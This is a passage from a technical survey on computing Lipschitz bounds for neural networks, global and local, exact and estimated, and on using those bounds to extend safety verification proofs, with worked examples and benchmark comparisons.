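This works even though LipSDP lets each neuron's slope vary independently between 0 and 1, ignoring the fact that only one of the two neurons is active at a time. If the slopes are s₁ and s₂, the network's slope is s₁ − s₂, which always lies between −1 and 1. Changing a sign in the last layer can make the bound loose. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but its slope in terms of s₁ and s₂ is s₁ + s₂. Since LipSDP must allow for both slopes being 1, its bound is 2, no better than the norm product.

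With more layers, the matrix grows to include every hidden neuron, but the method still needs only one multiplier per neuron. Syed and Hu show that a particular choice of multipliers gives exactly the norm product. The smallest LipSDP bound is therefore never larger than the norm product.

Fazlyab and colleagues call the version with one multiplier per neuron LipSDP-Neuron. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier per layer and takes less computation. On networks with one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for 500 neurons and 735 seconds for 3,000, so six times as many neurons took about 140 times as long. LipSDP-Layer took 473 seconds for 3,000 neurons.

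LipSDP can be applied to deeper networks by splitting them into pieces, bounding the Lipschitz constant of each piece and multiplying the bounds. With five-layer pieces, LipSDP-Neuron took about 12 minutes on a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Each cut brings back some of the looseness of the norm product, because the bounds are multiplied.

The same paper tested the tightness of its bounds on networks with five hidden layers trained on MNIST. The LipSDP-Neuron bounds were lower than those of two competing methods and close to what the paper calls a naive lower bound on the true constant. That figure is the spectral norm of the product W_last × … × W₂ × W₁, which is the network's steepest slope if all its ReLUs are active at once. If no input activates them all, the figure can exceed the true constant, so being close to it does not prove that the bounds are tight. For ReLU(x)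 − ReLU(−x), the figure is 2 and the true constant is 1.

However, it is a lower limit on what LipSDP-Neuron can return, because the method has to allow for every neuron having slope 1. The experiment therefore shows that the bounds were close to the best this method can achieve. It shows that they were close to the true constants only if some input activates every ReLU, which is common with one hidden layer and many inputs but not guaranteed with five hidden layers.

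### The error in the coupled version

Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed LipSDP-Network, which adds a multiplier for every pair of neurons to make the bound more accurate. Pauli and colleagues showed that this version is wrong because it can return a number far below the true Lipschitz constant.

The idea behind it was that all the neurons use the same activation function, so the slope limits should also apply to the difference between two neurons. They do apply to the values. If one ReLU receives a and another receives b, their outputs differ by between 0 and 1 times a − b. But the matrix inequality works with changes between two inputs, and the original Lemma 1 assumes that the slope limits apply to the difference between two neurons' changes:

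(δ₁ − δ₂)((Δ₁ − Δ₂) − (δ₁ − δ₂)) ≥ 0.

To disprove this, Pauli and colleagues let one ReLU's input rise from −1.5 to 0 and another's from 0 to 1. The inputs change by 1.5 and 1, and the outputs by 0 and 1. The expression is then (−1) × (0.5 + 1) = −1.5, which the lemma's matrix form doubles to −3. The paper prints −2, but this error doesn't affect the argument because any negative value disproves the lemma.

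They also gave a complete network for which the method fails. It has two tanh neurons and computes tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5, which follows the cosine function to within 0.0843 between −π/2 and π/2. Its Lipschitz constant is about 1, but LipSDP-Network certifies any positive bound. The input has the same weight in both neurons, so Δ₁ equals Δ₂, and the false inequality then implies that δ₁ equals δ₂. The output is the difference between the two neurons, so this would make it constant. An engineer who used this result would get an unlimited extension radius.

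The correction keeps T diagonal, with one multiplier per neuron and none for pairs. Pauli and colleagues state the theorem in this form, and LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer both use a diagonal T. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review from July 2026, still takes its set of allowed multipliers from the original Lemma 1. Anyone who implements LipSDP from such a description should check that T is diagonal.

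### Polynomial optimization

Another approach treats the neurons' slopes as unknowns. For the two-neuron network, the network's slope is s₁ − s₂. With more hidden layers, the slopes of successive layers multiply, so the network's slope is a polynomial in all of them. The largest size this polynomial can reach while every unknown stays within its limits is a Lipschitz bound. Finding that maximum exactly is difficult, so LiPopt (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) solves an easier problem whose answer is at least as large. According to *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, LiPopt exploits the polynomial's sparsity and applies to differentiable activations and the largest-change norm, which most of the other methods do not address directly.

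The replacement problem must not underestimate the Lipschitz constant. SeqLip, which Virmaux and Scaman introduced in 2018, also searches over slopes, but its greedy algorithm can miss the maximum. Fazlyab and colleagues warn that its answer may be below the true constant, so it cannot support a safety proof, although SeqLip appears in many comparisons of Lipschitz bounds.

### Splitting the program by layer

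LipSDP's matrix becomes very large for deep networks, but most of it is zero because each layer connects only to its neighbours. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this pattern to replace the one large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones. The method has an adjustable parameter, τ, for seeking tighter estimates, but *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) reports that only τ = 0 gives valid bounds, because of the error in the coupled version.

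Xu and Sivaranjani go further and process one layer at a time. Their method, ECLipsE, carries a matrix S from each layer to the next. It starts with S₁ = I. At layer k, it chooses a diagonal matrix of multipliers Λₖ and computes, in the scaling that Syed and Hu use,

Sₖ₊₁ = 2Λₖ − Λₖ Wₖ Sₖ⁻¹ Wₖᵀ Λₖ.

The multipliers are acceptable if Sₖ₊₁ is positive definite, meaning that vᵀSₖ₊₁v > 0 for every nonzero vector v. After the last hidden layer, the Lipschitz bound is the square root of the spectral norm of W_last S⁻¹ W_lastᵀ. Together, these small conditions are equivalent to LipSDP's large one. Any looseness relative to LipSDP comes from fixing each layer's multipliers before considering most of the later layers. ECLipsE chooses them by solving a small semidefinite program that also accounts for the next weight matrix.

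A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, avoids semidefinite programs. It sets every multiplier in layer k to 1 divided by the spectral norm of Wₖ Sₖ⁻¹ Wₖᵀ. For the two-neuron network, W₁W₁ᵀ has spectral norm 2, so both multipliers are 1/2 and S₂ = I − ¼W₁W₁ᵀ. This matrix leaves the vector (1, 1) unchanged, so the final expression is 1² + 1² = 2 and the bound is √2, or about 1.41. This is between the norm product of 2 and the true constant of 1. The full ECLipsE method can give bounds arbitrarily close to 1.

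For n hidden layers of m neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani give the computational complexity as order n⁴m⁴ for LipSDP, nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast. Doubling the number of layers therefore multiplies LipSDP's computation by 16 but only doubles that of the other two. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, they describe LipSDP's complexity as exponential in depth, which contradicts both their earlier formula and Syed and Hu's description of LipSDP as having a polynomial-time guarantee.

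In tests on random networks with 80 neurons per layer and a 15-minute limit, LipSDP-Neuron failed at 30 layers and LipSDP-Layer at 50. CPLip, a method by Combettes and Pesquet, gave the tightest bounds on small networks but returned no bounds beyond 20 layers. Both ECLipsE methods worked up to 100 layers, with bounds close to those of the corresponding LipSDP versions.

With a 30-minute limit, ECLipsE failed on 50-layer networks once the layers had 300 neurons. ECLipsE-Fast needed only 15.63 seconds for 50 layers of 1,000 neurons.

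A semidefinite solver returns an approximate answer, which may slightly violate the constraint. The software in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* therefore checks whether the solver's multipliers satisfy the matrix inequality. If they don't, it switches to a formula that always gives valid multipliers.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Syed and Hu found that other multipliers often give a better bound than ECLipsE-Fast's with the same amount of computation. Multiplying ECLipsE-Fast's multipliers all by any number c between 0 and 2 still gives a valid bound. For the two-neuron network, the bound becomes √(2/c), so c = 1.9 lowers it from 1.41 to 1.03. They call the version with scaled multipliers ECLipsE-SN. Another version, ECLipsE-GC, is faster than ECLipsE-Fast because it replaces the spectral norm with sums of absolute values along the rows of a matrix. A third, ECLipsE-Shift, treats the diagonal of the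 matrix separately.

No version gave the lowest bound on every network. On networks with three layers trained on MNIST, ECLipsE-Shift gave the lowest bounds, from 17.32 to 19.04, which were 3% to 8% below those of ECLipsE-Fast. On random networks with 100 neurons per layer, ECLipsE-GC did best. Its advantage was 3% at 20 layers and 9% at 100 layers, where it lowered the bound from 74.57 to 67.64. But on the MNIST network with 400 neurons per layer, ECLipsE-GC gave 21.38, worse than ECLipsE-Fast's 19.92.

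The best value of c also varied. Setting it to 1.3 improved the bounds on the MNIST networks but worsened them on the deep random ones. Syed and Hu therefore recommend computing all the versions with several values of c and keeping the lowest result, which is safe because each result is a proven bound. The largest improvement on the MNIST networks, lowering L from 18.79 to 17.32, increases every extension radius by only about 8%.

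*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* has the broadest recent comparison, testing 13 algorithms on random ReLU networks with 5 to 25 layers of 10 to 60 neurons, with a limit of 10 minutes per run. Some of the algorithms are local, so their results apply only near a chosen input. With 40 neurons per layer, SeqLip failed even at 5 layers, and the Combettes and Pesquet method failed at 20. LipSDP's bounds were among the tightest, and ECLipsE's were somewhat looser. ECLipsE-Fast ran almost instantly. LipDiff, which was designed to make LipSDP use less memory, gave the loosest bounds. Xu and Sivaranjani had earlier found that LipDiff sometimes returned bounds 10,000 to 1,000,000 times the norm product on networks with 50 layers.

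The choice between these methods has changed little since. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (September 2026) still describes ECLipsE as nearly as tight as LipSDP and ECLipsE-Fast as typically looser, with the versions by Syed and Hu often falling below ECLipsE-Fast.

Most of these comparisons report each bound as a fraction of the norm product, because the true Lipschitz constants of networks of this size are unknown. A bound of half the norm product is an improvement, but it could still be many times the true constant. The test networks are small by current standards, and many have random weights, so they may behave differently from trained networks.

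### What the hardness results imply

*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Virmaux and Scaman, 2018) proved that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so, as with verification, no known algorithm is fast on every network. *Exactly computing the local Lipschitz constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) proved that, under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee even an approximation within a fixed factor of the true constant for every ReLU network.

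The difficulty is working out which combinations of active neurons can occur. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has only two neurons, so we can easily see that they are never active together. In a larger network, there may or may not be an input that produces the steepest combination.

The result of Jordan and Dimakis implies that each fast method in this section gives bounds that are far too large on some networks. Good results on random networks therefore don't guarantee a tight bound for a particular trained network. Better methods are still possible, but none can be both fast and tight on every network.

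The hardness results concern only how close a bound comes to the true constant, so they don't make any of the bounds less valid. A valid bound is always easy to get, since the norm product provides one.

They also don't show that any particular network is hard. For example, if all the weights of a ReLU network are zero or positive, its exact constant is the spectral norm of W_last × … × W₂ × W₁, however many neurons it has. This is because large positive inputs activate every neuron that can affect the output, and turning any of them off can't make any slope larger.

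For other networks, an engineer can look for evidence that the bound is tight. For any two inputs, the distance between their outputs divided by the distance between the inputs is a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant. If a search finds a pair with a ratio of 15 and the proven bound is 17, the bound is at most about 13% too large. If the largest ratio it finds is 2, the bound may be very loose, or the search may have missed the inputs where the network's output changes fastest.

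## Computed bounds for a neighbourhood

A global bound has to allow for the steepest part of the network, even if that part lies far from the verified region. Take the network

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(10x − 10).

The network's graph is flat below 0, has slope 1 between 0 and 1, and has slope 11 above 1, where the second ReLU switches on. Suppose a verifier has checked the inputs from 0 to 0.5, whose outputs also run from 0 to 0.5. If outputs up to 0.9 are safe, the output gap is 0.4. The global Lipschitz constant is 11, so the extension radius is only 0.4/11, or about 0.036.

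Between −1 and 1, however, the second ReLU stays off and the local constant is 1. This gives a radius of 0.4, which extends the proof to all inputs from −0.4 to 0.9. No method could extend it further to the right, because f(0.9) is exactly 0.9.

The same thing happens in larger networks, because many ReLUs stay either active or inactive throughout a small region. A local method has to allow for the worst case only in the ReLUs that can switch.

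### Staying inside the neighbourhood

Now suppose outputs up to 2 are safe. The local constant of 1 does not hold beyond x = 1, where the slope is 11. Dividing the gap of 1.5 by this constant gives a radius of 1.5, which would wrongly certify every input up to 2 as safe. For example, the input 1.5 is unsafe because f(1.5) = 1.5 + 5 = 6.5.

To avoid this mistake, let L(R) be a Lipschitz bound for all inputs within distance R of the verified region. The proof compares a new input with the nearest verified one, and L(R) applies only if both lie in that neighbourhood. The extension radius is therefore

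min{R, gap / L(R)}.

Lemma 1 of *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) states the rule for classifiers, using the top class's lead over each other class in place of the gap. In the example, the neighbourhood that ends at x = 1 has R = 0.5, so the radius is 0.5 and the proof extends only to x = 1.

A larger neighbourhood raises the cap R, but it can also raise L(R) and so lower the ratio gap/L(R). The best R is where the cap and the ratio meet. If the ratio is larger than R, a larger neighbourhood may give a better result, and if it is smaller, a smaller neighbourhood may. In the example, any R above 0.5 includes part of the steep section, and the ratio drops from 1.5 to 1.5/11, or about 0.136, so the best R is 0.5. Every trial gives a valid radius, so an engineer can try several neighbourhoods and keep the largest result.

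Combining several neighbourhoods works better still. Imagine moving in a straight line from the verified region to a new input at distance r. At distance t along the way, the slope is at most L(t), so the output changes by at most

∫₀ʳ L(t) dt,

which is never more than r × L(r). Zhang and colleagues prove this for distances from a single input, and the same argument works for a region. In the example, the slope is at most 1 for the first 0.5 and at most 11 after that, so the output can rise by 0.5 + 11(r − 0.5). This reaches the gap of 1.5 at r = 0.5 + 1/11, or about 0.591. The proof then covers inputs up to 12/11, where the output is exactly 2. In practice, one computes L at a few distances and uses the bound from the far end of each stretch.

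### Interval bounds on the derivative

Most local methods bound the network's Jacobian, a table of derivatives with one row for each output and one column for each input. For a ReLU network it is the product

J = W_last × S_last × … × W₂ × S₁ × W₁,

where each S is a diagonal matrix that holds 1 for every ReLU that is on and 0 for every ReLU that is off. Under the largest-change norm, the size of J is its largest absolute row sum, as for a single weight matrix.

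Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in the same paper as their hardness result, prove that the local Lipschitz constant is the Jacobian's largest size in the region. At a crease, where the derivative doesn't exist, they use the Clarke Jacobian, which contains the derivatives on all sides of the crease and every weighted average of them. They state the theorem for any open region, but the region must also be convex. For example, a function can be flat from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3 but rise in between, so its derivative is zero on both pieces while its Lipschitz constant over the two together isn't. The extension proof still holds because it only uses the straight line from a new input to the nearest verified one, which stays inside the neighbourhood.

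The simplest algorithms first pass the neighbourhood through the network to find a range for the number entering each ReLU. If the range is entirely positive, the ReLU's slope is 1, and if it is entirely negative, the slope is 0. Otherwise the slope could be anything from 0 to 1. The algorithms then multiply the matrices, keeping a lowest and a highest value for each entry.

With one hidden layer, each entry of the Jacobian is the sum over neurons of input weight times slope times output weight. To get the highest value, the algorithm sets each unknown slope to 1 if the product of the neuron's two weights is positive and to 0 if it is negative. For f on inputs between −1 and 1, the first neuron's slope is unknown and the second's is 0, so the derivative lies between 0 and 1. If the neighbourhood extends to 1.1, the second slope is also unknown, and the derivative's upper limit rises to 11.

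A local bound can also be exact where LipSDP's global bound is loose. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but LipSDP's global bound is 2. For x between 1 and 3, the first ReLU is on and the second is off, so interval bounds give a slope of exactly 1. For x between −1 and 1, interval bounds can't determine the slope of either ReLU, and the upper bound is 2 again.

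Fast-Lip, which Weng and colleagues published in 2018, applies this idea to ReLU networks layer by layer. According to Zhang and colleagues, its bounds deteriorate quickly as networks get deeper. Their own algorithm, RecurJac, reduces the loss by combining layers before it takes the worst case. Consider

g(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x + 5) + ReLU(5 − x) − 10)

for x between −1 and 1. Both inner ReLUs are on, and their sum is always 10, so g is 0 throughout. Interval arithmetic puts the number entering the outer ReLU between −2 and 2, which leaves its slope s unknown. If we work backwards from the output, the derivative with respect to each inner ReLU lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying these ranges by the input weights, 1 and −1, and adding gives a derivative between −1 and 1.

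RecurJac instead uses the signs of the backward derivatives. Here both are at least zero, so the algorithm can determine the worst-case slope in the layer below. It fixes that slope and merges the two neighbouring weight matrices into one. The merged weight is 1 − 1 = 0, so the derivative is s × 0 = 0. Each merger removes one layer, and the algorithm repeats the process on the remaining network. It uses the wide ranges only where a derivative's sign is unknown.

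Zhang and colleagues timed the calculation of local bounds for a ten-layer image classifier with 7,808 hidden neurons, using one processor core. Fast-Lip took 2.4 seconds per bound and RecurJac took 10.5 seconds. Versions of RecurJac that work forwards from the input sometimes gave slightly tighter bounds, but took between one and five hours.

For a three-layer classifier of handwritten digits with 1,024 neurons per layer, RecurJac guaranteed that the runner-up class could not overtake the winner within an average radius of 0.0226, compared with 0.0180 for Fast-Lip. The radius is the largest change allowed to any pixel. For a four-layer network trained to resist adversarial images, RecurJac's radius was 0.0735, 74% larger than Fast-Lip's 0.0423.

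### Linear bounds and branching

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, replace the intervals with straight lines, a technique borrowed from neural network verifiers. Suppose a backward derivative J lies between −1.5 and 1.5 and passes through a ReLU with an unknown slope, so the result could be anything between J and 0. RecurJac bounds the result between −1.5 and 1.5 whatever J is. Shi and colleagues bound it above by 0.5J + 0.75 and below by 0.5J − 0.75. The upper bound is 1.5 when J is 1.5, but falls to 0 when J is −1.5. Because each line depends on J, errors in different layers can cancel. They prove that no other valid line is tighter, and show that their method becomes RecurJac if the lines have to be flat.

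When the result is still too loose, branch and bound can tighten it. The algorithm picks a ReLU whose state is unknown and creates two cases, one with it on and one with it off. It bounds each case separately, and the larger of the two bounds is valid for the whole neighbourhood. It then splits the case with the loosest bound and repeats the process until time runs out. The largest remaining bound is valid whenever the search stops.

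Several methods were tested on a three-layer network with 64 neurons in each hidden layer, around one input of 16 numbers. The neighbourhood contains every input in which each number is within the stated distance of its value in the original input. LipMIP, an exact method, was stopped after 1,000 seconds.

| Distance | Norm product | RecurJac | Linear bounds | Linear bounds with branching | LipMIP |
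|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33.02 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 |
| 0.05 | 33.02 | 16.17 | 16.00 | 15.82 | 15.71 |
| 0.1 | 33.02 | 20.25 | 17.45 | 16.30 | 102.64 (stopped) |
| 0.2 | 33.02 | 65.28 | 40.34 | 32.70 | 244.47 (stopped) |

At 0.01, every local method finds the exact constant, which is less than half the norm product. At 0.2, RecurJac and the linear bounds without branching give larger bounds than the norm product, even though the norm product holds for all inputs. Local methods should therefore always be run alongside a global one, and the smaller bound kept.

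These figures also show how to choose a neighbourhood. Suppose the output gap at this input is 3. The neighbourhood of 0.1 allows a radius of 3/16.30, or 0.184, so the cap of 0.1 applies. The neighbourhood of 0.2 gives 3/32.70, or only 0.092. The best single neighbourhood therefore gives a radius of 0.1. Adding up the stretches, the output changes by at most

0.01 × 15.49 + 0.04 × 15.82 + 0.05 × 16.30 = 1.60

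over the first 0.1. The remaining 1.40 lasts for another 1.40/32.70, or 0.043, so the radius is 0.143.

The bounds are much larger for image classifiers. Shi and colleagues averaged them over 100 test images for each network. For a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits, the norm product was 3,257. RecurJac gave 1,091 in 0.22 seconds, linear bounds gave 688 in 5 seconds, and branching lowered this to 397 in 52 seconds. For a four-layer convolutional network, which applies small filters across the whole image, a minute of branching lowered the bound only from 5,473 to 5,459. For a six-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the norm product was about 365 million and the linear bound was 1.05 million.

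The last result is a 350-fold improvement, but the bound is still too large to be useful for extending a proof. With a score margin of 10 and pixel values from 0 to 1, a bound of 1.05 million gives a radius of about 0.000005, roughly 1/800 of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The bound of 397 gives 0.0126, or about three such steps. Shi and colleagues say their method still has difficulty with networks that have tens of convolutional layers.

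Bounds on the Jacobian also show the direction in which an output moves, which a Lipschitz constant does not. Between −1 and 1, the derivative of the kinked network f is never negative, so moving left can't raise the output. If the property only sets an upper limit on the output, the proof therefore extends to −1 instead of stopping at −0.4. Shi and colleagues used their bounds this way on a network that predicts whether someone has a high income. For 98 of 100 people, they proved that the network's confidence in a high income never falls as weekly working hours rise, with all other features fixed.

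### Exact local constants

LipMIP, by Jordan and Dimakis, computes the exact constant with mixed-integer programming, which is optimization where some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets an unknown that is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. Linear inequalities tie that unknown to the ReLU's input, and further inequalities describe the backward multiplication that produces the Jacobian. The solver searches for the input and the combination of ReLU states that make the Jacobian largest.

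The calculated slope can be wrong at creases. The function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) always equals x, so its slope is 1, but the software library PyTorch calculates a slope of 2 at x = 0 because it takes the slope of ReLU there to be 0. The error is safe in this example because it overestimates the slope. Jordan and Dimakis prove that such errors affect only a vanishingly small set of networks, those whose weights happen to line up the creases in a special way.

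The experiments compared bounds from other methods with the exact local Lipschitz constant, computed by LipMIP. The first test used networks with 60 hidden neurons that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, in neighbourhoods where each pixel could change by 0.1. LipMIP took 69 seconds on average. Fast-Lip took 0.002 seconds, but its bounds were 63% too large. Bounds from LipSDP were 114% too large, and those from the norm product were 213% too large. LipLP, a version of LipMIP that lets the on-off unknowns take fractional values, took 0.23 seconds and gave bounds 39% too large.

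The ranking changed on networks with 70 hidden neurons and 10 inputs, where the neighbourhood was the whole cube of inputs between 0 and 1. Fast-Lip's bound was 388% too large and LipLP's 362%, but LipSDP's was only 39% too large. Few ReLUs have a known state over a region this large, so a local method loses its main advantage. In another experiment, the fast methods' errors grew as a network was trained, so results on untrained networks may understate these errors.

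Other researchers have looked for ways to confirm that a bound is exact without a full search. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) compute an upper bound by semidefinite programming and use the dual problem to test whether the bound equals the true constant. Their program is too slow for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they build a smaller network that gives the same outputs near the chosen input. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) derives optimization problems that give lower and upper bounds, and conditions under which these bounds are exact.

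*ExLipBaB* (2026) extends exact branch and bound to networks with any piecewise linear activations. The algorithm keeps lower and upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant throughout and can stop once they are close enough. If the search starts from all possible inputs, it finds the global constant. The hardness results still apply, so the running time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

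### Curvature bounds for smooth networks

Some networks use smooth activations such as tanh instead of ReLU. Their slope changes gradually, which gives another way to bound it near a known point. Let G be the length of the gradient at an input x₀, and let K be a Lipschitz bound for the gradient itself, so that K limits how sharply the function can curve. At distance t from x₀, the slope is at most G + Kt. Adding this up along a straight line of length r gives

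|f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ ∫₀ʳ (G + Kt) dt = Gr + ½Kr².

The new output is safe as long as the right-hand side is at most the gap m. Solving the quadratic equation gives the radius

r = (√(G² + 2Km) − G) / K.

For a whole verified region, G has to be the largest gradient length anywhere in it.

For a single tanh neuron at x₀ = 2, the curvature formula gives a larger safe radius than the global Lipschitz constant. The neuron's output there is 0.964 and its slope is 0.071. Its steepest slope anywhere is 1, and the curvature bound K is 0.770. If outputs below 0.5 are unsafe, the output can fall by 0.464 and still be safe. The global Lipschitz constant therefore gives a radius of 0.464, while the curvature formula gives 1.01. The true distance to the unsafe inputs is 1.45.

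Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, were the first to compute proven curvature bounds for deep networks. They use them to search for the nearest input at which a rival class draws level. Let f be the winner's lead over the rival, and let d be the distance to the nearest input where f = 0. For any number η, the smallest value of

½‖x − x₀‖² + η f(x)

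over all inputs x is at most ½d², because at that nearest input the second term is zero. So each η gives a lower limit on d. Finding the smallest value is normally difficult, because f can have many dips. But if η lies between 0 and 1/K, the squared distance curves upwards at least as strongly as η f can curve downwards. The sum is then convex, and standard methods can minimize it. If the minimum falls exactly where f = 0, the resulting distance is exact. This happened for 44% of images on a two-layer network trained on handwritten digits, 23% with three layers and 20% with four.

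With a curvature penalty added during training, certified accuracy on these networks was 70%, 58% and 53%, compared with about 45% for networks trained with interval bounds. Without the penalty, K can be very large for deep networks, which makes the certificates very small. The comparison therefore shows the combined effect of the training and the certificate.

Later work has made the curvature bounds local and added another order of detail. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, also use the curvature at x₀ and a bound H on how quickly the curvature can change. If λ is the strongest curvature at x₀ towards the unsafe side, or zero if there is none, the output moves towards that side by at most

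Gr + ½λr² + ⅙Hr³.

They describe their method as the first practical way to compute H for a network. The cubic bound helps most at short distances. It is guaranteed to be at least as good as the quadratic bound when r is at most 3(K − λ)/H, and the quadratic bound beats the plain Lipschitz bound when r is less than 2(L − G)/K. For the tanh neuron, λ is 0.136 and H is 2, so the cubic bound gives a radius of 0.99, slightly worse than the quadratic bound's 1.01. Entesari and Fazlyab compute all three bounds and use the tightest, which takes almost no extra computation.

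ReLU networks have no finite K, because their slope jumps at each crease. Their curvature is zero away from the creases, but putting K = 0 into the inequality can give a false radius. For the kinked network at x = 0.5, where the slope is 1 and the gap to the limit of 2 is 1.5, it gives a radius of 1.5, the same false result as before. Replacing each ReLU with a smooth approximation doesn't avoid the problem, because K grows as the approximation gets closer, and the old proof applies to the original network, not the smoothed one.

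### Verifying the larger region directly

To bound the Jacobian over a neighbourhood, an algorithm first needs a range for the input to each ReLU. Carrying these ranges forward through the network gives an enclosure of its outputs over the whole neighbourhood. If this enclosure fits inside the safe set, the larger region is verified without a Lipschitz bound.

For the kinked network with inputs from 0 to 12/11, the first ReLU outputs at most 12/11 and the second at most 10/11. The network's output is therefore at most 2, which is the limit. One pass of interval arithmetic proves as much as the Lipschitz argument, which needed several neighbourhoods.

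The advantage of direct verification is even clearer when both methods are exact. Jordan and Dimakis point out that exact verifiers based on mixed-integer programming encode only the forward calculation, while LipMIP must also encode the backward one. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is therefore a larger problem than verifying the same region. It also yields less information. A complete verifier can prove any property that holds in the region, but the exact constant can fail to do so because it allows for the steepest slope in every direction.

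With incomplete methods, either approach can be tighter. For the network g, interval arithmetic bounds the output between 0 and 2, whereas RecurJac computes a derivative of 0, which together with g(0) = 0 shows that the output stays at 0. A verifier that uses linear bounds gets the same result because it records that the two inner ReLUs cancel.

If one pass is inconclusive, direct verifiers can also branch on the input region or on the states of ReLUs, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports that its verifier outperformed strong branching verifiers without branching. It allowed the branching methods 150 seconds per problem, while Shi and colleagues spent up to 60 seconds branching on a single local Lipschitz bound, so direct verification and Lipschitz bounding can take similar amounts of time.

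Splitting the input region works best when there are few inputs. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses a Lipschitz bound K_Φ to limit how much the function being checked can vary within each box, and cuts boxes in half until the bounds are precise enough. The number of boxes is at most of the order of

(√n × K_Φ / δ)ⁿ

for a unit cube with n inputs and a tolerance of δ. With K_Φ = 10 and δ = 0.1, this is 20,000 boxes for two inputs and about 560 billion for five. These are worst-case figures, but they show why a smaller Lipschitz bound also makes direct verification faster: halving K_Φ divides the five-input figure by 32.

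The Lipschitz argument has an advantage when the original enclosure took a long search to compute. A single direct pass over the enlarged region starts again without the old splits, and may give a much looser enclosure than the old one widened by Lκ. The argument also gives a partial result when the full neighbourhood isn't safe. For the kinked network with a limit of 2, direct verification of the inputs from 0 to 1.5 fails, so the engineer has to guess a smaller region and try again. The Lipschitz bounds identify the safe part, up to 12/11, without further verification.

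## Evidence from sampled points

Bounding the slope of a large network over a neighbourhood can be slow, and the bound may be too loose to use. Running the network on single inputs is quick, so researchers have also looked for evidence of safety in samples. Some estimate the Lipschitz constant from the slopes at sampled inputs, but this doesn't prove safety because the samples can miss the steepest part of the network. Others start from a proven Lipschitz bound, which guarantees that any input close enough to one found safe is also safe, and check enough inputs to cover a whole region. This can prove the region safe, but the number of inputs to check grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

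### Estimating the constant with CLEVER

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced CLEVER, a score that estimates how far an image can change before a classifier might change its answer. For an image x₀, let g be the winning class's score minus a rival's. The algorithm draws 1,024 random points from a ball of radius R around x₀, computes the length of g's gradient at each one, and keeps the maximum length. It repeats this 500 times.

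The largest of these is a lower limit on the local Lipschitz constant. To guess how much higher the constant lies, CLEVER fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. Under this distribution, the probability that a maximum is at most y is

G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)ᶜ) for y < a,

and 1 from a upwards, so a is a ceiling that no maximum exceeds. CLEVER uses the fitted a as its estimate of the constant, and the score is min{g(x₀)/a, R}, the same capped formula as for a proven local bound. The choice of distribution comes from a theorem in extreme value theory. If the maxima of larger and larger batches, suitably rescaled, settle into a stable distribution, it must belong to one of three families, and the reverse Weibull is the family with a ceiling.

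The method works on networks far too large for exact methods. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, one batch took 5 seconds on a graphics processor, so 500 batches take about 42 minutes for each image and rival class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 were usually enough.

Weng and colleagues compared the scores with attacks, which search for a small change that makes the classifier choose the rival class. If the score were a safe distance, no attack could succeed within it. On ResNet-50 and a smaller network, MobileNet, the score exceeded the size of a successful attack for at most 4% of the images. On Inception-v3, this happened for 15% to 25% of the images, depending on the rival class. They note that the differences between the score and the attack size were fairly small in these cases, but the score was still not a safe distance for those images.

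### Goodfellow's objection

Goodfellow (2018) wrote in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His counterexample takes an ordinary classifier and rounds every pixel of its input up to a multiple of 1/255. The rounding barely affects the classifier, and an attacker can fool it about as easily as before. But the rounding function is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so the gradient is zero at almost every input. CLEVER therefore treats the classifier as constant and gives it a very high robustness score.

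A staircase function has no Lipschitz constant, so CLEVER was arguably never meant for it. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp that takes up a fraction δ of the step, which makes the function Lipschitz. A random value of a single input lands on a ramp with probability δ. If δ is one billionth, the chance that any of CLEVER's 512,000 samples lands on a ramp is about 1 in 2,000. The chance is higher for an image, because each pixel has its own ramps, but one can always offset this by making the ramps narrower.

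This can happen even without a deliberately built staircase function, because rounding inside a computer can turn a very small gradient into exactly zero. CLEVER doesn't detect this, so someone who gets a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

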